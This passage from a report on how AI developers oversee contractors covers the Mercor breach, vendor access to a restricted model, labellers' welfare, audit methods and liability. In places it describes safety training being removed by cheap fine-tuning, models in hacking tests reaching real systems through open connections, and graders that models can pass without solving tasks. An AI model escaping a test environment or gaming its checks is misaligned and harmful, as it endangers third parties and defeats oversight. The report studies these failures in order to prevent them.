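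In the earlier example of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer would become a provider only by using more than about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own documents might use 10²¹, which is tens of thousands of times below that threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A customer could do the same to a newer model while staying far below the compute threshold, if the developer's checks on fine-tuning didn't stop it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would classify thousands of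 harmless customers as providers and still miss fine-tuning on this scale.

The developer is better placed to act because it can screen the examples that customers upload, repeat its safety tests on the tuned model and refuse to run a model that fails. It should do the same when a contractor delivers a tuned model, since the contractor may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals while improving something else. However, the developer cannot check what people do to the weights once anyone can download them.

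### The Mercor breach

Contractors also know confidential information about a developer's work, including what the developer is trying to teach its next model. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor supplies expert data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. The code collected passwords and access keys from any computer where it was installed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers got a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by compromising Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

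Mercor has confirmed the main points. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to affected workers, says that the malicious code let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. The Next Web dates the poisoned release to 27 March, which is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that began on 24 March. Mercor (2026) also said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected.

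The larger claims come from people suing Mercor and from the hackers, who have good reason to exaggerate if they want a ransom. Mercor has good reason to play the breach down because it faces lawsuits. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen the company's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Kannegieter reports four terabytes, including source code and video interviews. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit allege that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people.

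It is still unclear how much the intruder learned about developers' training methods. Kannegieter noted soon after the breach that outsiders did not know whether the stolen files included labelled data or details of how developers train their models. Mercor later said the effect on customers' data was limited because its experts work on many customers' own platforms, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

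Mercor's clients responded differently to the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and later ended it after a security review, Teiss reports. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims.

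A developer could have examined Mercor carefully without looking at LiteLLM or Trivy. It can't inspect every free library that its contractors use, but it can limit the information a contractor holds by removing project names, sending each team only the data it needs, and requiring the contractor to delete files when a project ends. If experts work on the developer's own platform, less of the data reaches the contractor's computers, but the contractor's staff then need accounts on the developer's systems, and someone has to control their access.

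### Access to Mythos Preview through a vendor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using it without authorisation since the day it was announced.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

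The remaining details come from Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed by other outlets. The group met in a private Discord chat and included someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group knew the pattern partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. VKTR noted at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access.

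If Bloomberg's account is right, a breach at one contractor helped people misuse their access at another. Even if they guessed the model's web address, the system should have refused them unless their accounts had permission to use that model. A developer that gives contractors access to restricted models should approve each person by name, limit each account to the models the job requires, and watch for use unrelated to the job. The developer should do this itself, because a vendor can misjudge how sensitive a new model is.

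### The workers' own safety

Some of the labelling work that makes a model safer for its users can itself injure the people who do it. To build a filter that blocks descriptions of child abuse, for example, a developer needs examples that someone has read and labelled. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

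Content moderators do similar work for social media. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes contract workers in Ghana who had to review depictions of murder and sexual abuse. One read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day. Workers reported depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. These are workers' accounts and don't measure how common such injuries are.

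Insecure work is widespread in data labelling. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, describes the whole workforce as hidden and undervalued. A survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity found poor conditions in the United States too. Highly qualified workers can also lack job security. Futurism, citing New York Magazine, reports that contracts for Mercor's experts often end without warning.

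Independent checks of the contractors are rare. Fairwork, a research project that rates digital employers, had assessed only four of SOMO's 30 intermediaries, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. According to Silva, two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI called the ratings too subjective, and Appen said it had since introduced rates that at least match local minimum wages.

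One of the workers Sama made redundant in Nairobi told Arends that she had earned about $230 a month before tax. She said Meta's software had tracked her productivity and her bathroom breaks. Sama offered counselling to the workers it dismissed, but she didn't trust the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers. A worker who distrusts a counsellor is unlikely to tell them that the material is making her ill, so counselling works better if the counsellor doesn't report to the worker's managers.

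### Who should look after the workers

Technology companies usually argue that the firm that employs the workers is responsible for them. Meta took this position over its contractor Sama, and Google has taken it in court cases about other contractors. The argument has some merit, because the employer hires the workers, runs the office, knows local law and can see when someone is struggling. A client in California can't do these things well for people in Nairobi. Scale AI goes further and argues that the people on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work.

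Silva argues that the clients bear responsibility because their prices and deadlines determine what contractors can offer workers. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, a year after American workers on the project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and no public evidence proves that the rise was the reason. But Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and other contractors could easily conclude that paying more is risky. If Meta's software measured bathroom breaks at Sama, it is hard to argue that Meta had no influence on working conditions there.

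Each company could be made responsible for what it controls, whatever the courts decide about legal liability. The developer chooses the material, the deadline and the price, so it should warn the contractor about disturbing content, remove what it can, limit daily exposure and pay enough to cover counselling and proper wages. The employer should organise shifts, let people refuse a task without losing pay, and provide the counselling. Amazon checks the security of the labelling vendors it recommends to cloud customers, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions. Amazon could add a few questions about pay and exposure at little cost.

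A client may avoid asking about workers' safety because close supervision could make it look like their employer, as with American chemical plants. Rules that protect clients who check on workers' safety would remove that excuse. Such rules would have little to build on in Kenya. AFP reported in October 2025 that the country had no law on labelling work and that a workers' association was drafting its own code of conduct.

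Treating workers better would probably improve the models too. Workers are often the first to see that an instruction is wrong or that a grader is easy to fool, but Futurism reports that Mercor's experts don't know whose model they are training. A developer could let workers report faults to it directly, using a code number in place of its name if it wants to stay anonymous, and forbid the contractor from punishing anyone for reporting.

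## How oversight of contractors is audited

An audit compares what an organisation does with what a rule, contract or policy requires. Three kinds of audit can examine a contractor's work for an AI developer, and each produces a report for different readers.

In a supplier audit, the developer examines the contractor. For the 20,000 medical labels in the earlier example, it might visit the labelling firm, ask how the firm checks workers' pharmaceutical training, and compare the firm's records with a sample of labels. In an internal audit, the developer's own auditors examine the managers who hired the firm. They would ask whether anybody at the developer drew a sample, who could reject the batch, and what happened the last time someone rejected one. In an external audit, an outside organisation examines the developer and may or may not examine its contractors too.

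| | Supplier audit | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer, sometimes the contractor | The developer | Usually the developer; the government if a regulator does it |
| What the auditors see | Whatever the contract opens to them: premises, records, staff | The developer's contracts, test results and staff | What the developer agrees to show, or what the law lets a regulator demand |
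| Who gets the report | The manager who uses the work, and the contractor | The board and senior executives | The developer's board and executives, perhaps a regulator; the public often gets a summary |

The findings of a supplier audit may never reach the board, because they go to the manager who ordered the work. Internal auditors can fix this by reading the supplier audits and reporting any pattern to the board. But they can enter a contractor's offices only if the contract allows it, and they can examine a subcontractor only if the contractor's agreement with the subcontractor gives them that right.

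### Joint audits by nuclear utilities

American nuclear utilities share much of the work of auditing suppliers. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*, all the country's nuclear utilities and several foreign ones formed NUPIC in 1989. NUPIC evaluates firms that supply safety-related parts and services.

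A supplier must have at least five customers that run nuclear plants to qualify for a NUPIC audit, according to BIC Magazine's *Conco's division gets on NUPIC supplier approval list*. One utility leads the audit. The lead auditor normally agrees a date with the supplier six to eight months ahead, according to Larson (2022) in *Audit Team & Supplier Interface*. Ninety days before the audit, every member receives notice and a draft of the auditors' worksheet. After the audit, any nuclear utility can use the supplier once it has approved the audit for itself.

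The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts NUPIC's joint audits of suppliers as an alternative to its own inspections. NRC staff observe selected audits and publish reports on what they saw, but they don't observe many. In the 2025 fiscal year, the NRC observed one NUPIC audit and inspected 13 suppliers itself.

AI developers could use similar joint audits, since they often share contractors. Four of them used Irregular for hacking tests, and Mercor supplied data to at least three. In a joint audit, auditors could have asked Irregular for proof that its test machines were offline and shared the answer with every client. Joint audits would also spare contractors some of the "audit fatigue" seen in the offshore industry.

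The main obstacle to a joint audit is secrecy, because a team drawn from several developers might see what each of them is training its next model to do. Outside auditors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. The audit could be limited to matters that don't reveal any client's plans, such as network settings, staff vetting and incident handling.

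Sharing an audit can also cause every client to miss the same problems, which is a good reason to require each of them to read it before relying on it. NUPIC's timetable is too slow for AI, because eight months after a developer books an audit, the contractor may be testing a different model with different software.

### The 2024 audit of Boeing and Spirit

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off. The aircraft was about two months old. Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage, and Boeing had assembled the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that damaged rivets could be replaced, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place.

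The FAA then audited both companies. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and Spirit's in Wichita, Kansas. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice, compared with one or two weeks for a routine audit.

Much of the work consisted of product audits, each of which looks at a particular part, assembly or process. Boeing failed 33 of 89 (37%) and Spirit failed 7 of 13 (54%), according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), citing The New York Times. These rates don't establish that Spirit's work was worse, because Spirit had only 13 audits, the two companies do different jobs, and a failure could be anything from a missing signature to a dangerous part.

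An audit that checks only paperwork can miss how the work was done. Popular Science's *Dish soap, hotel key cards, and confusion* reports that Spirit's mechanics used dish soap as a lubricant on a door seal and checked a seal with a hotel key card. At Boeing, a mechanic measured a gap with a one-inch piece of a ruler that he carried in his wallet and had used for at least three years. He said that the other door mechanics did the same and that they had told the company they lacked the right tool. A quality inspector had watched him do it, but an auditor reading the paperwork would have seen only a completed measurement.

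The FAA gave its findings to Boeing and Spirit. It did not publish them, according to Associated Press' *Boeing audit turns up ‘multiple instances’ of ‘non-compliance issues,’ FAA says* (2024). The public learned the pass and fail counts from a leaked presentation. Six months later, the Senate subcommittee described the FAA's 116-page letter to Boeing, which listed 97 alleged breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. Airlines buying the aircraft had as much interest in those findings as Boeing did, and an AI developer's customers would have the same interest if its testing firm failed an audit.

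### Why 300 earlier audits weren't enough

The FAA had not neglected Boeing before the accident. It carried out more than 300 audits of the company's 737 and 787 factories and its suppliers over three fiscal years, when its own policy required 54. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined why serious problems persisted anyway. (DOT is the US Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs.)

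FAA inspectors largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They mostly came during the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times, such as pressurising the aircraft. The two aircraft models together have more than 6,800 final assembly processes. The FAA's system recorded a process only if the inspector found something wrong with it, so managers could not tell which processes inspectors had never audited.

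The inspectors also tended to treat each fault as a one-off. They recorded 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classed only three as systemic. One of the "isolated" faults was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. A company can correct a fault classed as isolated without looking for its cause. If six teams at an AI developer each reported one bad batch from the same data-labelling firm, the developer's auditors could make the same mistake and record six isolated faults.

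Supervision was weakest further down the supply chain. Boeing put its quality requirements in its contracts and expected suppliers to pass them on to their own subcontractors. In at least two cases, suppliers rejected the requirements and kept making parts. FAA inspectors didn't know which companies made what. One inspector had built a spreadsheet of more than 700 direct suppliers, which was an improvement, but it left out the suppliers' suppliers.

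The DOT Office of Inspector General's report is most useful to AI developers for its description of first article inspections. When a supplier begins making a part, it checks an item from the first production run against every requirement in the design. If the item fails any of them, the supplier corrects the process and repeats the inspection until an item passes. It also has to repeat the inspection after certain changes, such as a new design or factory.

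Only one of the seven fuselage sections of Boeing's 787 had a complete first article inspection, and it was the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. This does not prove that the inspections prevent errors, because there were only seven sections and a careful supplier would probably do well on both counts. One supplier did not do its first inspection until the 534th section it made. Faulty parts from 787 suppliers led to losses of more than $5.8 billion, mostly because Boeing had to rework aircraft it had already assembled.

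At Boeing, hundreds of later audits were a poor substitute for a full early check. A developer could likewise check all of a contractor's first training environment or first batch of labels before ordering more, and repeat the full check when the contractor changes its grader, instructions or subcontractor.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A developer that can't audit every contractor may ask for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. As with older ISO standards for quality and information security, the organisation sets a policy, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

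Three provisions of the standard deal with suppliers. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to control outside processes, products and services relevant to its AI management system. Annex control A.10.2 covers dividing responsibilities over an AI system's life between the organisation, its suppliers, its customers and other parties. Control A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. The accompanying guidance suggests requiring a supplier to take corrective action if its component doesn't perform as intended.

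The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation, such as the acceptable error rate for labels, the minimum time for a hacking test and the number of supplier audits. The organisation may also leave out an annex control if it justifies doing so in a document called the statement of applicability.

To get a certificate, the organisation pays a certification body, which reviews its documents and then checks a sample of its practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It is good evidence that the organisation had a working management system on the dates of the audit, within the scope stated on it. That scope might cover only a company's customer-facing products, for example, and leave out the team that builds training environments. The certificate isn't evidence that a model is safe or that a particular batch of labels is right.

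Auditors can certify a workplace that violates the standard they are checking. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the fire as a reason to study how auditors work.

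A developer that receives a contractor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should also ask for its scope, the statement of applicability and the latest audit findings. A contractor that won't share them may have a good reason, but the certificate then provides much less assurance.

### Do audits find real hazards?

Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied corrective actions, the fixes that auditors ask for. An audit that finds a serious hazard should lead to changes in equipment, staffing or the way people work. If the only fix is a new signature on a form, the audit has probably found a paperwork problem rather than a hazard. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *Audit masquerade: How audits provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems*. Bateman, writing in the safety magazine Safeguard, summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits were not effective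 at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster.

Corrective actions are an imperfect measure. A manager might fix a hazard on the spot, before it gets into the report, and a missing document can matter a great deal if it records a pressure test. The study also can't show how many accidents would have happened without the audits. But its conclusion fits the superficial repairs that the American offshore regulator found. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson, also lists a paper by him on how audits fail according to accident investigations. These investigations are a biased sample because they leave out the accidents that audits prevented.

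Short and colleagues studied why some auditors report more violations than others. They used the records of a large auditing company that inspected factories for Western brands between 2004 and 2009. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, because bad factories might get different auditors from good ones. They also controlled for the year, the number of auditors and the number of previous audits. The auditing company told them that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent the toughest ones to the worst factories.

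| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course in auditing skills | 0.14 more per audit |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
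| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more per audit, which could be chance |

More experienced teams reported more violations too, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

These effects are modest. When the factory paid, the average fell from 6.5 reported violations to 5.9, so auditors still reported most violations despite the conflict of interest. The study doesn't show whether the missing 0.6 were trivial or included serious violations, such as a locked fire exit. It also measures only what auditors reported, because nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so a stricter auditor isn't necessarily more accurate.

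Whether the results carry over to AI is uncertain. A blocked exit is easy to recognise, whereas finding a weak grader may take a day's work, so auditors' training probably matters more in AI than it did in the factories. Two measures cost little enough to adopt without better evidence: the developer should pay for supplier audits itself, and it should include at least one person new to the contractor on each audit team. Keeping one returning auditor as well would preserve knowledge of how the contractor works.

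### Outside audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes external audits much more thorough than those developers undergo today. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would interview staff and see confidential information, including training processes, governance records and model internals. The board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or an edited version.

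The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at company-level risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
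| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted across systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale is mostly about whether the company is telling the truth, but a company may also be honestly mistaken about its contractors' work. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic sincerely believed that its test machines were offline. An AAL-1 auditor who relied on the company's description would have repeated the error. Even proof that nobody at Anthropic was lying wouldn't have revealed it, because finding it required someone to test the connection.

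The proposal could cover contractors, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, information security and decision-making. Contractors handle parts of all three. An auditor could ask the developer for its supplier contracts and acceptance tests straight away. To inspect a cloud company's building or a labelling firm's records, the auditor would need the contractor's consent, which developers would have to write into their contracts in advance.

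To address the problem of payment, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want rules against companies shopping around for a friendly auditor, and research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know how little access assessors currently get.

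The EU Code relies on a developer's internal assurance function and on outside evaluators. If a contractor runs a dangerous-capability test, the internal auditors can reasonably treat how the developer hired and supervised that contractor as part of the risk management they examine, though the Code doesn't specifically direct them to.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, test the model. The Code calls for them to have "appropriate" access, information and time, and accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest what each of these could mean:

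- Best practice: black-box access (inputs and outputs only) and minimal information about the model.
- The state of the art: grey-box access, which adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and substantial information.
- More innovative: white-box access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information.

This interpretation is the researchers' own, and they expect the standards to change. In current practice, evaluators can get much less time than this interpretation calls for. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

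Outside evaluation can catch the effects of a contractor's mistake, but it usually does not identify the contractor. For example, evaluators with the lowest level of access might find that a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but they could not discover that a labelling firm's instructions contained the wrong dose, because they cannot see the training data. Evaluators with more information might trace the error to its source.

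METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is one of the closest things to an external audit that a frontier developer has undergone. The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

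Agreement on those grounds does not last long, since a more capable model would remove the main reason for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend attaching explicit conditions to an audit's conclusions and withdrawing the conclusions once those conditions no longer hold, an approach that would suit METR's finding.

The review covered one section of one report, on the behaviour of Anthropic's models, and did not examine suppliers. Contractors' work could still affect its conclusion, because a flawed training environment can teach a model to misbehave. METR's separate investigation of the four Irregular incidents involves a contractor more directly. METR can get access to Anthropic's records through its agreement with Anthropic, but Irregular would have to grant access to its own.

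### Reading the runs or checking the setup

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. An auditor could have tried to find the problem earlier by reading a random sample of those runs.

If the auditor reads a share *f* of the runs, each bad run has a probability of 1 − *f* of escaping. All six escape with a probability of about (1 − *f*)⁶, so the chance of finding at least one is:

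P = 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

An auditor who reads 1% of the runs has a 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, chance of reading at least one of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance, the fraction read, *f*, must satisfy (1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.05, which makes *f* about 39%. The last column of the table assumes that readers fail to recognise half of the bad runs they read.

| Share read | Number of runs | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if readers miss half |
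|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 26% |
| 39% | about 55,400 | 95% | 73% |
| 79% | about 111,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reading 55,400 runs at ten minutes each would take one person more than 9,000 hours, or about five years of work. Ten minutes is optimistic, since each affected run involved at least ten hours of activity by the model. Software can read far more than a person can, but neither can find a bad run that isn't on the list, such as the one Anthropic's first search missed.

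Checking the setup takes much less time. If the runs used 500 different test environments and a technician spent five minutes trying to reach the internet from each, the whole job would take about 42 hours. The check would also find a faulty connection before any model had misbehaved, because the fault is present on every run, even though the models used it in very few.

A connection test only checks whether an environment can reach the internet. It would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, and it can't detect a model cheating inside a properly sealed environment. Auditors should therefore still read some runs. Instead of choosing them at random, it makes sense to start with the longest runs, because Irregular's incidents usually came late in a run, and with any runs that contacted an unexpected address.

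### A short audit plan

Suppose a developer's internal auditors have three weeks to examine how the company manages its outside hacking tests and its data contractors. They could choose five contracts based on what the contractor can affect or see, rather than on price, and include at least one that nobody has audited before. The developer should give the auditors accounts that expire when the audit ends.

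Records to request:

- a list of contractors and known subcontractors, with the models, data and systems each can reach
- the document that divides safety tasks between the two companies, with a name beside each task
- the settings of every test environment, and the date and result of the last connection test
- the full check of each contractor's first delivery, and of the first one after any major change
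- batches or reports that the developer rejected, and warnings that somebody dismissed as false alarms
- last year's faults, grouped by contractor across all teams, with the cause and the repair.

People to interview:

- the manager who ordered the work, about who set the deadline and whether a bad result would have delayed a release
- the contractor's engineer who set up the tests, separately from the developer's engineer, to see whether their descriptions match
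- labellers or experts who did the work, without their supervisors, about which instructions they ignore and what tools they have improvised
- someone on a night or weekend shift, if the contractor runs tests then.

Tests to repeat:

- try to reach the internet from a sample of test machines, including some that the contractor didn't select
- have a qualified person relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels
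- tell the strongest available model to pass several training environments without solving the tasks
- pick one label and trace it from the worker to every model trained on it
- ask for the account of someone who has left the contractor, and confirm that it no longer works
- recheck two faults that managers reported as fixed last year.

The auditors should do some of the tests without notice if the contract allows it. They should let the managers and contractors correct factual errors in the draft, then send the report to the executives and the board's risk or audit committee at the same time. Each serious finding needs an owner, a deadline and a date for someone else to repeat the test.

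## Who answers in law for a contractor's work

If an audit misses a contractor's mistake and somebody suffers a loss, a court may have to decide who pays. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a client usually doesn't have to pay for harm that an independent contractor causes, although an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. An independent contractor is a person or firm that decides for itself how to do the job.

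The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, gives this rule in section 409. It explains that the client has no right to direct how the contractor works, so the contractor is better placed to prevent accidents and to include their cost in its price. The commentary acknowledges that the rule now serves mainly to introduce its exceptions.

A developer can therefore be accountable for a test in aviation's sense and still owe nothing to the person it harmed.

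### A test with an open connection

Suppose a Californian developer hires a testing firm with 30 employees to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. The firm builds the test on its own machines and tells the developer that they are offline, but a technician has left a connection open. The model reaches the internet, breaks into the server of a dental-supplies wholesaler and deletes its orders. The wholesaler, which had never heard of either company, loses $10 million.

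The wholesaler can sue the testing firm for negligence, but the developer has more money. Four exceptions to the general rule might let the wholesaler sue the developer for the firm's mistake.

**Careless selection.** Under section 411 of the Restatement, a client is liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care to hire a competent contractor, because hiring the wrong firm is the client's own mistake. Here the wholesaler would have to show that a reasonable developer would have turned this firm down. If the firm had a good record and the developer checked it, the claim fails.

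**Retained control.** Under section 414, a client that keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. English courts reason similarly. Thompsons Solicitors' *contractors can have duty of care to sub contractor employees* describes a case in which a contractor rewiring a London hotel hired another firm to install the fire alarms, and one of that firm's workers fell through a skylight and died. The Court of Appeal accepted that the main contractor could owe him a duty of care because it had agreed to liaise closely and had kept the right to supervise.

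In the invented case, the developer has to answer for writing the prompt and switching off the model's misuse filters. It probably doesn't have to answer for the network, because the Restatement's commentary says that a general right to inspect work, stop it or make suggestions isn't enough to make the hirer liable for a contractor's work.

This exception can discourage developers from supervising contractors, because a developer that approves the network settings takes on a risk it could have left with the tester. The exception had this effect at American chemical plants.

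**Unusually dangerous work.** Section 416 applies when the client should recognise that the work is likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions. A client shouldn't escape the consequences of dangerous work by paying somebody else to do it. A hacking test without filters fits the rule fairly well. The obvious danger is that the model attacks a real company, and the special precaution is to keep it offline.

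English law counts fewer activities as dangerous. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited the exception to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A hacking test on a machine that really is offline is reasonably safe, so the wholesaler would probably lose on this point in England.

Under section 424, if a statute or regulation requires a client to provide particular safeguards for other people, the client is liable when its contractor fails to provide them. The client can't delegate this duty by contract, because the legislature chose who should carry it. No California statute appears to require a developer to isolate a hacking test in a particular way.

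English judges have also recognised such duties without a statute. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could not delegate its duty to her, largely because she was a child in its care. A wholesaler with no connection to the developer couldn't use this argument.

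### The developer's own negligence

The wholesaler's best argument may be that the developer itself was careless, for example because it never asked for proof that the machines were offline. This claim doesn't depend on any exception. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect lawsuits over AI agents to be decided by whether the company that created, tested or deployed the agent took precautions against foreseeable harm. They add that such harm gets easier to foresee as incidents become more common. A developer could have called an open connection at a testing firm a surprise in early 2026, but could hardly have done so after the Irregular incidents became public in July.

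A developer could not fully defend itself by showing that other developers didn't ask for proof either. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 American case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them, but the court still found the owner negligent, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A connection test is also a small burden, since it takes only a few minutes. Kierans and colleagues also argue that American courts can use voluntary standards, such as the NIST framework, as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

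The wholesaler has another problem, because the Restatement sections above concern physical harm to people or property, and the wholesaler lost data and money. American courts have disagreed about whether deleting data damages property, and negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial loss.

| Changed fact | Likely effect on the claim against the developer |
|---|---|
| Another client had told the developer about an earlier escape from this firm's tests | Much stronger, for careless selection and for the developer's own negligence |
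| The developer's engineer approved the network settings | Stronger, because the developer controlled the part that failed |
| The developer asked for a connection test and the firm sent a false result | Weaker, because the developer took a sensible precaution |
| The model damaged a machine or injured somebody | Stronger, because the harm is clearly physical |
| The firm is bankrupt | No stronger in itself, but if both companies were negligent, California generally lets the wholesaler collect all its financial loss from the developer |

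### Associated Octel

British safety law puts more responsibility on the client. Section 3(1) of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers, as far as is reasonably practicable, to run their "undertaking", or business, so that it doesn't expose people they don't employ to health and safety risks.

Associated Octel ran a chemical plant in Cheshire. During a shutdown, a contractor called RGP was repairing a tank's lining when acetone vapour caught fire and badly burned an RGP employee. A court convicted Octel in 1993, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed its appeal in November 1996, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996).

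Octel argued that the repair was RGP's undertaking and not its own. *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester* (1994) gave this argument some support. In that case, a judge set aside a client's conviction, reasoning that a client who could have controlled a contractor but left it to work as it thought fit was not conducting that work.

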